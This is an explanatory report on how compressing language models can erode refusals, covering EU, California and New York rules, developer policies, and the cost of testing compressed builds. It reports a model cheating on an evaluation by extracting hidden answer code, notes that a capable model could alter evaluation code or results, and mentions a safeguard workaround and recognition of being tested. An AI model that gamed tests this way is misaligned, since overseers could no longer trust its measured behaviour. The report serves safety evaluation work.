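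The first build fails the refusal test, so the shop tries a Q4_K_M build, the 4-bit format with the best record on refusals. The shop tests it on 1,200 fresh prompts, because the International Network warns against reporting results on the same data used to choose the settings. In the table, a positive net loss means the build did worse than the original.

| Test | Cases | Became worse | Became better | Net loss (points) | 90% interval | Result |
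|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First build: refuses harmful requests | 1,200 | 84 | 48 | 3.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 | Fails |
| Second build: refuses harmful requests | 1,200 | 62 | 56 | 0.5 | −1.0 to 2.0 | Passes |
| Answers harmless requests | 1,200 | 40 | 30 | 0.8 | −0.3 to 2.0 | Passes |
| Avoids stereotypes in open-ended answers | 1,200 | 38 | 33 | 0.4 | −0.7 to 1.6 | Passes |
| Answers correctly in English | 800 | 34 | 30 | 0.5 | −1.1 to 2.1 | Passes |
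| Answers correctly in Turkish | 800 | 52 | 28 | 3.0 | 1.2 to 4.8 | Fails |
| Makes no wrong tool calls | 500 | 31 | 24 | 1.4 | −1.0 to 3.8 | Inconclusive |

A build can easily fail one of six tests by bad luck. If an unchanged build has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it has only a 26% chance of passing all six. Raising this to 80% would require a 96% chance of passing each test, which would take more prompts. But the Turkish result is unlikely to be bad luck, because its whole interval is above zero.

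The harmful requests included 150 for other customers' personal data, and the second build refused them all. By the rule of three, it could still comply with up to 2% of such requests. The shop considers this rate too high, so it restricts the assistant's database permissions to the current customer's records.

Finally, the shop checks the filter that reads the assistant's replies. The original complied with 120 of the harmful requests and the second build with 126. The filter caught 108 of the original's harmful replies (90%) and 112 of the second build's (89%). With so few harmful replies, the test could have missed a 7-percentage-point fall in the catch rate.

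The shop releases the second build for English and keeps the 16-bit version for Turkish. Staff must approve refunds until a larger test settles the question about tool calls. They review a sample of live replies in case the filter misses more than before. The tests of refusals and bias follow published recommendations, but the margins and the release decision are the shop's own judgement. OpenAI says it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a release may no longer hold. The shop does the same, and its approval lapses if anyone changes the weights, the cache format, the serving software, the chat template or the temperature.

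## What do laws and developers' own rules require?

The online shop tested its 4-bit build voluntarily. The main laws on advanced AI models apply to the companies that train the largest ones, and require little of anyone who compresses someone else's model. Neither EU nor US state rules name a test that a quantised or distilled version must pass, even for the largest developers. The EU goes furthest, because it treats a developer's own compressed versions as part of the model the developer must assess.

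### A developer's own versions in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different kinds of task. The thresholds are based on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ calculations. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The model's provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market, must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

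For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, so the model counts as general-purpose but is below the threshold at which systemic risk is presumed.

Providers distil, quantise and merge their models so often that it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. In paragraph 23 of the guidelines, the Commission therefore treats the results as one model. The model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run and includes whatever the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. A provider that quantises its own model has not made a new one, but the rules still cover the quantised version, because the provider has to keep its documentation up to date and assess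 systemic risk throughout the lifecycle.

The rule suits quantisation, which starts from finished weights, better than distillation, where the student can have a large pre-training run of its own. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, for example, describes using distillation to train the smaller models in the family. The guidelines mention distillation as a way of developing a single model, but they also start each lifecycle at a large pre-training run. They don't explain which of these determines whether such a student counts as a separate model. If it does, and it used fewer than 10²⁵ calculations, its provider may have to do far less testing.

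The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### When someone else compresses the model

An outsider who changes a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical test, the Commission asks whether the change used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

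Quantisation never comes close to the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. For the model with 70 billion weights, that threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴ calculations. Calibrating it on 1,000 records of 32,768 tokens each, as Beam's developers did with their model, would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations even if each token took as much compute as in training, which is about 150,000 times less than the threshold. Architecture search also stays well below the threshold. NVIDIA's Puzzle method, for example, needed less than 1% of the original model's training tokens.

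If the outsider doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. An outsider could still train a model with 70 billion weights on about 79 billion more tokens before reaching the lower threshold.

The Commission chose this test because it thinks a change above the threshold is likely to alter the model's risks in ways the original provider could not have foreseen. That is sensible, but changes below the threshold aren't necessarily predictable. Some of the 4-bit builds in Kadadekar's audit lost most of their refusals, although making them took a tiny fraction of the original training compute. These results show that the compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed. They don't show that the models the Commission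 worries about most would lose their refusals in the same way, because the audited models were small and far from posing systemic risk.

Because the one-third test is only indicative, the European Commission could in principle hold someone other than the original developer responsible for a change that used little compute but removed a model's safeguards. This looks unlikely, since the Commission explains in its frequently asked questions that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that it wants most developers to build on existing models without excessive regulation. It also accepts that few modifications meet the test today, and may change its approach as the technology develops.

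Even an outsider who crossed the threshold would have duties only for the modification itself if the original were an ordinary general-purpose model. If the original posed systemic risk, the Commission would presume that the modified model did too, and the outsider would have to notify the Commission and carry out the full set of risk assessments.

### How distillation counts

A company that trains a student model on another developer's model, the teacher, has to work out which computation to count towards the student's total. The Commission's general rule is to count everything that contributed to the student's abilities, but it excludes the computation used to train the teacher.

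Suppose a company takes an open model with 8 billion weights and trains it on 20 billion tokens of private text generated by a teacher model with 400 billion weights. Each model's original developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Generating a token takes about 2 calculations per weight, a third as many as training on one.

| Computation | Amount | Does it count towards the student's total? |
|---|---|---|
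| Training the 8-billion-weight starting model | 7.2 × 10²³ | Yes, because the student reuses its weights |
| Writing the 20 billion tokens | 1.6 × 10²² | Yes, because the text is not public |
| Training the student on that text | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | No |

The student's total is about 7.4 × 10²³, or 7% of the threshold for systemic risk. If the teacher's training counted, the student would be well above the threshold. The company would probably not be the student's provider, because it used only about 2% as much compute as was used to train the starting model.

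*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), legal advice from Technology's Legal Edge, states that developers of both distilled and quantised versions must count the computation behind the original model. This is right for quantised versions, which reuse the original's weights. For distilled versions, it conflicts with paragraph 122 of the Commission's guidelines, which lets developers leave out the teacher model's training.

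The exception makes practical sense because the company may not know how much computation went into the teacher. But it also means that a student could acquire dangerous abilities from a teacher with systemic risk without the presumption applying to it. Under the Act, the Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but someone first has to notice how capable the student is.

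### When a developer has to test again

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out in detail how the provider of a model with systemic risk can meet its duties. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign it has to show the Commission that it meets those duties in some other way.

The Code's glossary defines a model as all the versions that together create its systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any that people use widely. So if a developer evaluates a 16-bit model but serves most of its customers a 4-bit build, the Code requires it to assess the 4-bit build too. Signatories must also describe the versions they release in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report has to explain how the versions differ in risks, safeguards and test scores.

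Under Measure 1.2, signatories run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose and justify themselves. These tests can be automatic and don't have to meet the Code's full standards. The Code suggests basing the trigger points on time, training compute, stages of development, user access, the computation available when the model runs, or the tools it can use. It doesn't mention compression. A developer could make every new number format a trigger point, which would be sensible and take little effort, but it could also leave compression off its list.

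If the lighter tests turn up a problem, the developer has to look more closely or repeat the full risk assessment. It can reuse any part of the earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its report on a released model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined, for instance because the model's capabilities or tendencies have changed. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the signatory must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

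Rounding a model to 4 bits is certainly deliberate, but without testing, the developer usually can't know whether it undermines the safety case. A developer that finds a large drop in refusals must reassess the model before release, but one that never compared them may believe it has no grounds to do so. The lighter tests in Measure 1.2 should prevent this, but only if they include refusals.

A lower running cost could also be a reason to reassess a model. The Code gives an increase in the computation available to a running model as an example of a material change. A build that is cheaper to run has much the same effect, because an attacker can afford more attempts. This connection is not in the Code, so a developer could argue that the computation per request has not increased.

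Signatories must also state in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their case for a model's safety. A developer could list the format and software changes that void the shop's approval, making each an explicit reason for an update.

### The "similarly safe or safer" route

The Code sets lighter duties for models that resemble one the developer has already shown to be acceptable, called the safe reference model. Under Appendix 2, a new model qualifies for these lighter duties on a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, if it meets three conditions.

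1. The developer has looked for ways the risk could arise and doesn't foresee any that differ materially from those for the reference model.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a small increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and has no other reason to think the risk has risen.

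The developer of a qualifying model doesn't need to have it evaluated by independent outsiders before release, give outside researchers free access to it afterwards, or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the updates that the Code otherwise requires every six months for its most capable models. The developer still has to assess the risks itself and explain to the AI Office why the model meets the conditions.

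The case for this route is that experts' time is scarce. Samwald and colleagues want the effort to be proportionate to the risk and see no need to repeat assessments that remain valid. Under the Code, a full evaluation should usually get at least 20 business days, and the Commission acknowledges that the supply of outside evaluators is still developing. Having them test an 8-bit copy of a model they have just tested would take them away from new models, where they are more likely to find a problem. Quantisation also rarely adds dangerous abilities, so a result carried over from the original model will usually be right.

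The benchmarks may not measure what compression changes. A compressed model that has lost a little ability and many of its refusals easily passes the second condition, which requires only that its scores be no higher. The third condition mentions tendencies and safeguards, but it rules out only differences the developer knows of, so it doesn't rule out a loss of refusals that the developer has never measured.

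The AI Office has some basis for a stricter reading. Developers have to leave a safety margin wide enough for missing information and measurement error. Enough researchers have reported changed refusals after rounding that a developer can hardly call such changes unforeseeable. Still, it would be simpler for the conditions to require a direct comparison of refusals. For an ordinary quantised build, this might take a few thousand prompts and no outside experts, so the route would keep most of its advantage.

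The second condition is also hard to apply literally. Suppose a copy is exactly as capable as the reference model, so that chance alone decides which scores higher on each of five independent benchmarks. The copy would score no higher on all five only about once in 32 times. Whether it meets the condition therefore depends on how large a margin counts as "negligible", and the Code gives no figure. A developer could set an equivalence margin, but nothing requires it to do so before seeing the scores.

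The reference model may have weaknesses of its own. It must normally have gone through the full assessment, but the Code also accepts any model released before the Code's publication if the developer knows it well enough and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped, so a compressed build could stay in use during that time based on a result that no longer holds.

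Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, complains more broadly that providers decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that the rules don't compel them to disclose these choices as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The Code partly addresses this complaint for companies that have signed it, because they have to justify their use of the lighter route to the AI Office and keep track of key decisions. But the public may see none of this for a compressed model, since the lighter route removes the duty to publish a summary.

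### Enforcement and recent changes in the EU

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

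The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, though they reportedly include developers of some of the most advanced models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler sees the requests as a sign of what the AI Office expects from providers. The AI Office could use the same power to ask which build of a model a company evaluated and which one it serves. If the answers were inadequate, the AI Office could run its own evaluation.

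The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has applied since 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. They include requirements on accuracy and robustness, and they cover the finished system, whichever version of a model it contains. They could therefore catch a badly compressed model that the rules for general-purpose models miss, but not before December 2027.

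### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and explain how much outside evaluators were involved.

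California's law doesn't define a substantial modification. Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer could say that every new number format counts, or that quantisation never does. This gives developers more freedom than the EU's Code, whose signatories must reassess a model before releasing a change that undermines their safety case. But the California law requires developers to publish their rules, so outsiders can criticise them.

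When a developer modifies an earlier model, SB 53 counts the computation used to train the original, so a quantised copy of a covered model stays above the threshold. A distilled model trained from scratch might fall below it, because the law's definition doesn't mention the computation used to train the teacher model. Outsiders who only compress a model are not covered, since the duties fall on developers who trained a model above the threshold.

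New York's RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, went further on distillation. It covered models distilled from the largest models if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. A 2026 amendment, which brought the law closer to California's, removed distilled models from the definition. The original text would have covered a distilled model trained for $20 million, but under the amended text that model is covered only if its own training compute is large enough. The Act takes effect in January 2027.

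The original rule would have been hard to apply to a student trained on a mixture of texts from several teachers. But it took into account that a student can become dangerous with much less computation than its teacher, which a threshold based only on the student's own training misses.

State laws also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

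### What developers commit to and publish

OpenAI's rule is looser than the EU's Code. It ordinarily exempts versions of a model below its "High" threshold from additional safety measures, while the Code requires benchmark scores and a written justification before a developer can follow lighter requirements. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI has described how its safety work fits the Code. For models with systemic risk in Europe, it would make sense for OpenAI to apply the Code's stricter conditions to derived versions as well.

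Anthropic's policy in 2025 also focused on gains in capability. It required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one Anthropic had fully assessed, or when six months of further tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Compression alone would rarely have met the first condition. Such a policy directs testing towards new dangers, which is a reasonable priority, but it doesn't require developers to check whether a compressed version keeps the original's safeguards.

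Small models can still get their own assessment. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it said its tests had found only limited risks related to weapons, so it applied a lighter safety standard than it had to the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Separate testing can thus spare a developer unnecessary safeguards as well as reveal missing ones.

Developers that publish their weights have more reason to state the precision they tested, because anyone can inspect the files. OpenAI's statement for gpt-oss-120b is still the clearest example. NVIDIA's comparison of its Nemotron 3.5 Super builds leaves out refusals. A developer could close this gap in disclosure with one line in a model card, naming the build tested for each safety result and saying whether customers receive the same one.

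## Can testing be done as fast as models are released?

Some testing can be done as fast as models are released. Testers can compare a compressed build with its original on thousands of prompts within a day or so, at a cost of a few dollars to a few hundred. A full evaluation of dangerous capabilities takes experts several weeks, so nobody could repeat it for every number format and serving setting in use.

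### How fast new versions appear

The largest developers now release a major model every two or three months. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The gaps are 56 and 75 days, or about 40 and 53 business days.

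OpenAI separately assessed the two models in the November release, Astra and Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that only Astra met the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

Open models arrive faster because many companies publish them. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists fifteen notable releases on Hugging Face in the 29 days to 14 July 2026. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) dates at least five releases to a six-day period in February.

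Compressed copies follow a model's release within days or even hours. MiniMax M2.5, one of the February releases, came out on the 12th, and a volunteer had a quantised version online by the 16th. In March 2025 a community group set up a page for compressed copies of Qwen's QwQ-32B two hours after Qwen set up its own. Tencent's official quantised copies of its Hy3 model took up to eleven days.

Hugging Face had 2.96 million public models by August 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Volunteers and other outsiders make nearly all the converted versions. Qwen published 54 of the 28,531 conversions of its models to llama.cpp's GGUF format. Hugging Face, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen's, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. At that rate, more than 5,000 would appear during a four-week evaluation.

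Most of these are adapters (small sets of added weights) rather than compressed models. In *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset on the site, 70% of Qwen derivatives are adapters and only 7% are labelled "quantised". But GGUF conversions alone make up about 19% of Hugging Face's own total, so many quantised models probably lack the label. If those shares hold for new uploads, people publish roughly 13 to 40 quantised Qwen models a day.

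Just 1.5% of models on the site account for 99.2% of downloads, so a registry could concentrate on the popular ones. But even a popular model often comes in several versions. *EvoCache* (2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF collections and found 738 cases in which different publishers offered the same model in the same format. In 724 of them, the publishers had no file in common.

### How long evaluators get

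Testers of OpenAI's models had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, but by April 2025 they sometimes had less than a week, according to a Financial Times report that City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarises.

The longest time that outside evaluators have had with a model before its release varies by company. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, it was two to three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5, three to five for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than five for xAI's Grok 4. xAI's longest period met the EU Code's usual minimum of 20 business days, or four weeks, but OpenAI's did not.

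Governments have started to secure time to test models before wide release. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners from 26 June because the US government asked to evaluate it first, which added 13 days before the wider release.

Money limits testing too. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects published costs for tests of AI agents. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks. The table gives the cost of testing one agent once.

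| Benchmark | Task | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service for an airline | $0.31 to $180 |
| GAIA | Questions that need web searches and other tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Seven research engineering problems | $140 to $840 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

A single run is often not enough. On one customer service benchmark, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on one attempt to 25% if it has to succeed eight times in a row. Running everything eight times would have raised the leaderboard's bill to about $320,000. Larger token budgets also add to the cost, but AISI has found that tests with a fixed budget can understate agents' abilities in several fields besides cybersecurity, including software engineering and mathematics.

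Studies with people are even slower. RE-Bench collected 71 attempts by human experts, each lasting up to eight hours. That is up to 568 hours of skilled work, or nearly $57,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. A human baseline like this doesn't depend on the model, so testers can reuse it for every build.

### Comparing two builds is cheap

Suppose a tester sends 5,000 prompts to both the original model and a compressed build, and each reply is 500 tokens long. Together, the two models generate 5 million tokens. At prices quoted in April 2026, this would cost $2 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and $375 on Claude Opus 4.1, two older models at opposite ends of the price range. A tester with the weights could instead rent a GPU for about $2.50 an hour. If it produced 1,000 tokens a second, the job would take 1.4 hours and cost $3.50.

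An AI judge would have to read the 10,000 replies, which adds $1 to $150 at 1,000 tokens per reply, including the prompt and the instructions. People's time may be the largest cost. If the judge labels the two replies differently in 10% of the pairs, people checking those pairs would have 1,000 replies to read, which takes about 17 hours at a minute each.

With 10% churn, 5,000 prompts give a 90% interval of about plus or minus 0.7 points, which is precise enough for most purposes. The whole comparison can easily be finished between two releases. But reasoning models cost more to test. At 10,000 tokens per reply, the generated text alone would cost between $40 and $7,500.

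Well-known ways to shorten benchmarks don't help much here, because ranking different models is easier than detecting a small change in one. Researchers have cut the computation for ordinary benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200, and for agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5, while keeping the models in nearly the same order. But if a tester cut the 5,000 prompts to 100, the interval would widen to plus or minus 5.2 points.

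### Testing every configuration is not

An open model might be available in five number formats, run on three inference engines (the programs that serve it) and have four common sampling settings, which makes 60 configurations. If each takes 20 business days to evaluate, one team testing them in sequence would need 1,200 business days, or more than four and a half years.

The figure is a worst case, because several teams can work at once and the Code's 20 days include designing and debugging the tests, which evaluators need to do only once. But if the first configuration took 20 days and each of the others took two, the work would still take 138 business days, and OpenAI released two major versions in less time than that.

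The cheap comparison keeps pace much better. Sending 5,000 prompts to all 60 configurations would generate 150 million tokens, which would take about 42 hours on the GPU in the example and cost just over $100. With a margin of 2 points, an unchanged configuration would pass more than 99% of the time, so false alarms would be rare. But people could not check every disputed label, because reading the new builds' replies alone would take them nearly 500 hours. They would have to label a sample instead.

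The practical approach is to evaluate one build thoroughly and compare the others with it. This works for behaviour that shows up in short replies, but it is less reliable for abilities that appear only over long tasks and behaviour that develops over a conversation. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in realistic use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

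### Automatic checks before publication

*Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) provides the best evidence that routine checks are feasible. Patodiya gave 15 easy programming tasks to each of 305 builds from the official library of quantised models for Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. A build typically needed about 30 seconds to write its answers, so all 305 would take roughly two and a half hours on one consumer GPU.

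Seven builds failed almost completely. On a full set of 164 tasks, six solved none and the seventh solved six. They still wrote text at normal speed, and one answered a simple request with a fluent introduction and a function's name and description, but no code. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit builds of models with at most 4 billion weights. Patodiya found no sign that the library had tested any of its files, and at least five of the broken ones were still available in October, two months later.

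Fixing a compressed model often took as little effort as testing it. When Patodiya rebuilt the 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B with calibration data, it solved at least 106 of the 164 tasks, up from none.

A 30-second check catches only severe damage. A 2-bit build of a smaller Qwen model passed by solving 13 of the 15 tasks, but it solved only 10 of 49 others, compared with 28 for a 4-bit build. The check also covers only Python programming, so a build that no longer refused any request would pass.

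A registry could afford to do more. Suppose the 1,000 most popular GGUF collections contain five builds each, all small enough for one GPU. Sending 5,000 prompts to every build would cost about $8,700 at the speed and price assumed above, and a cheap AI judge would add about $2,500. The total is slightly more than the cost of running PaperBench once. The registry would also have to run the original models and pay people to check a sample of the judge's labels.

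### Testing the build that will ship

A developer can avoid a second round of testing by giving evaluators the final version. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it released the same version of Grok 4 that went through its last round of safety tests. OpenAI gave outside evaluators both early versions of GPT-5 and the final candidates for launch. But AISI tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic compared the findings with its own investigation of the final version.

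The final version of a model exists only shortly before release. Evaluators who wait for it have less time to test, but if they start earlier, the model may change. Their findings can also lead to changes. OpenAI adjusted what both GPT-6.2 models refuse after finding that they had become easier to trick with disguised requests, so any refusal rate measured before the adjustment was out of date.

Staged releases ease this conflict. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, in which the company first keeps a model isolated for research, then lets employees use it, and finally offers it to customers. The model must pass a safety review before each stage change. OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow down releases, and it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, altogether. A developer could add the compressed build to the last review with little extra work.

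Staging has limits even for hosted models. The outside tests of GPT-5 finished after OpenAI's employees were already using it widely. For open models, the final stage cannot be reversed.

### Choosing which configurations to test

Testers can also cut the 60 configurations to a representative few. If they start from one standard configuration and change one setting at a time, they need 10 configurations (1 + 4 + 2 + 3). This misses problems that arise only when two settings are combined. Covering every pair of settings takes 20 configurations, a third of the total.

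Prasad and Pal's results support the smaller number for at least one pair, quantisation and temperature, which they found rarely made each other's effects worse. Patodiya found that combining Ollama with two community builds of a DeepSeek coding model did matter. The builds came without a chat template, so Ollama used a generic one. They solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks with the generic template, and 98 and 101 with the correct one. Testing the builds with the correct template, or Ollama with other files, would have missed the problem.

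Skipping a format because a smaller one passed is also risky, since a build with more bits can perform worse. After calibration, the 2-bit builds of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved 106 to 113 tasks, but one kind of 3-bit build solved only 76 to 89.

### Signed records

Testers could identify the build they tested in a signed record. They would calculate a hash, a short code that changes if a single byte of the file changes, and sign it together with the serving settings and the results. Anyone who downloads the file could then recalculate the hash and check that it matches.

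Current records fall well short of this. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) scored how complete the available information was for models on Hugging Face. The highest score, shared by 269 models, was 68.7, which counts as only moderate. Many of these were quantised copies of well-known models, so compressed builds are not necessarily worse documented than others, but the descriptions on their pages were often incomplete.

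A record tied to the whole file would also be too strict. Four of the broken files in Ollama's library contained the same weights as Patodiya's rebuilds and differed only in metadata such as names and licences. Their hashes would not match, even though the models gave identical answers. Some of the mismatched files in the *EvoCache* study may therefore be the same build with different metadata. Hashing the weights separately from the rest of the file would let one test result cover all such copies.

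Those files were exact, uncorrupted conversions of the original models and still didn't work, so a record of where a build came from is useful only if it includes test results. Customers of a hosted model also need a way to confirm that the host is running the recorded build.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring a model after release can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within three days the US government restricted it, reportedly because Amazon had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for all users and restored it on 1 July with a new system for blocking such workarounds.

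This was possible because Anthropic ran the model itself. OpenAI likewise monitors its frontier models in most settings inside and outside the company. Nobody can monitor a compressed model running on a private laptop in this way. Monitoring also finds a problem only after users have encountered it, so it works best for harms that are small or easy to reverse.

### AI agents that run evaluations

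AI agents can already do much of the routine work of testing. Patodiya, an independent researcher, used Claude to write the analysis scripts and run the experiments on 327 files. An agent could watch for new builds, run the comparison and refer only the doubtful cases to a person.

People still need to check automated results. The scoring software in Patodiya's study marked one task as failed for every model, although most of the answers were right. Patodiya found and corrected the error, and the list of seven broken builds stayed the same.

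Testing AI agents adds further difficulties. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol but could not get a clear measure of its ability. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer, and the result depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. Scores can also depend on the software used to run the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a puzzle benchmark with one set of test software and 62.7% with the neutral standard version, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

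An AI evaluator could also be untrustworthy. OpenAI lists altering evaluation code or results among the ways a capable model could corrupt safety research, and GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it is being tested. A simpler program with fixed rules avoids most of this risk when comparing two quantised customer service models.

### Saving evaluators for new problems

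*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that the field already repeats too many tests, with developers, academics, auditors and journalists each paying to run the same benchmarks because most publish only a final score. It also argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening benchmarks combined.

Skilled evaluators are scarce too. The Code suggests that they have a doctorate or at least three years' relevant experience, and it excuses companies that can't find qualified outsiders despite searching early, for example through a public call of 20 business days. This scarcity is a good reason not to have evaluators test 60 versions of one model, but automatic comparisons need little of their time.

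Comparing a compressed model with its original would take half the computation if the original developer published its model's label for every test prompt. A volunteer could then run only the compressed build and use the published labels to calculate the churn and the paired shift. The labels would be even more useful for a model like Kimi K3, because someone who compresses it to fit on one server may have no machine large enough to run the original.

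Publishing harmful prompts and replies in full would be dangerous, and developers could train their models to pass a public test. A registry could avoid both problems by keeping the prompts private and running the comparison itself whenever someone uploads a new build.
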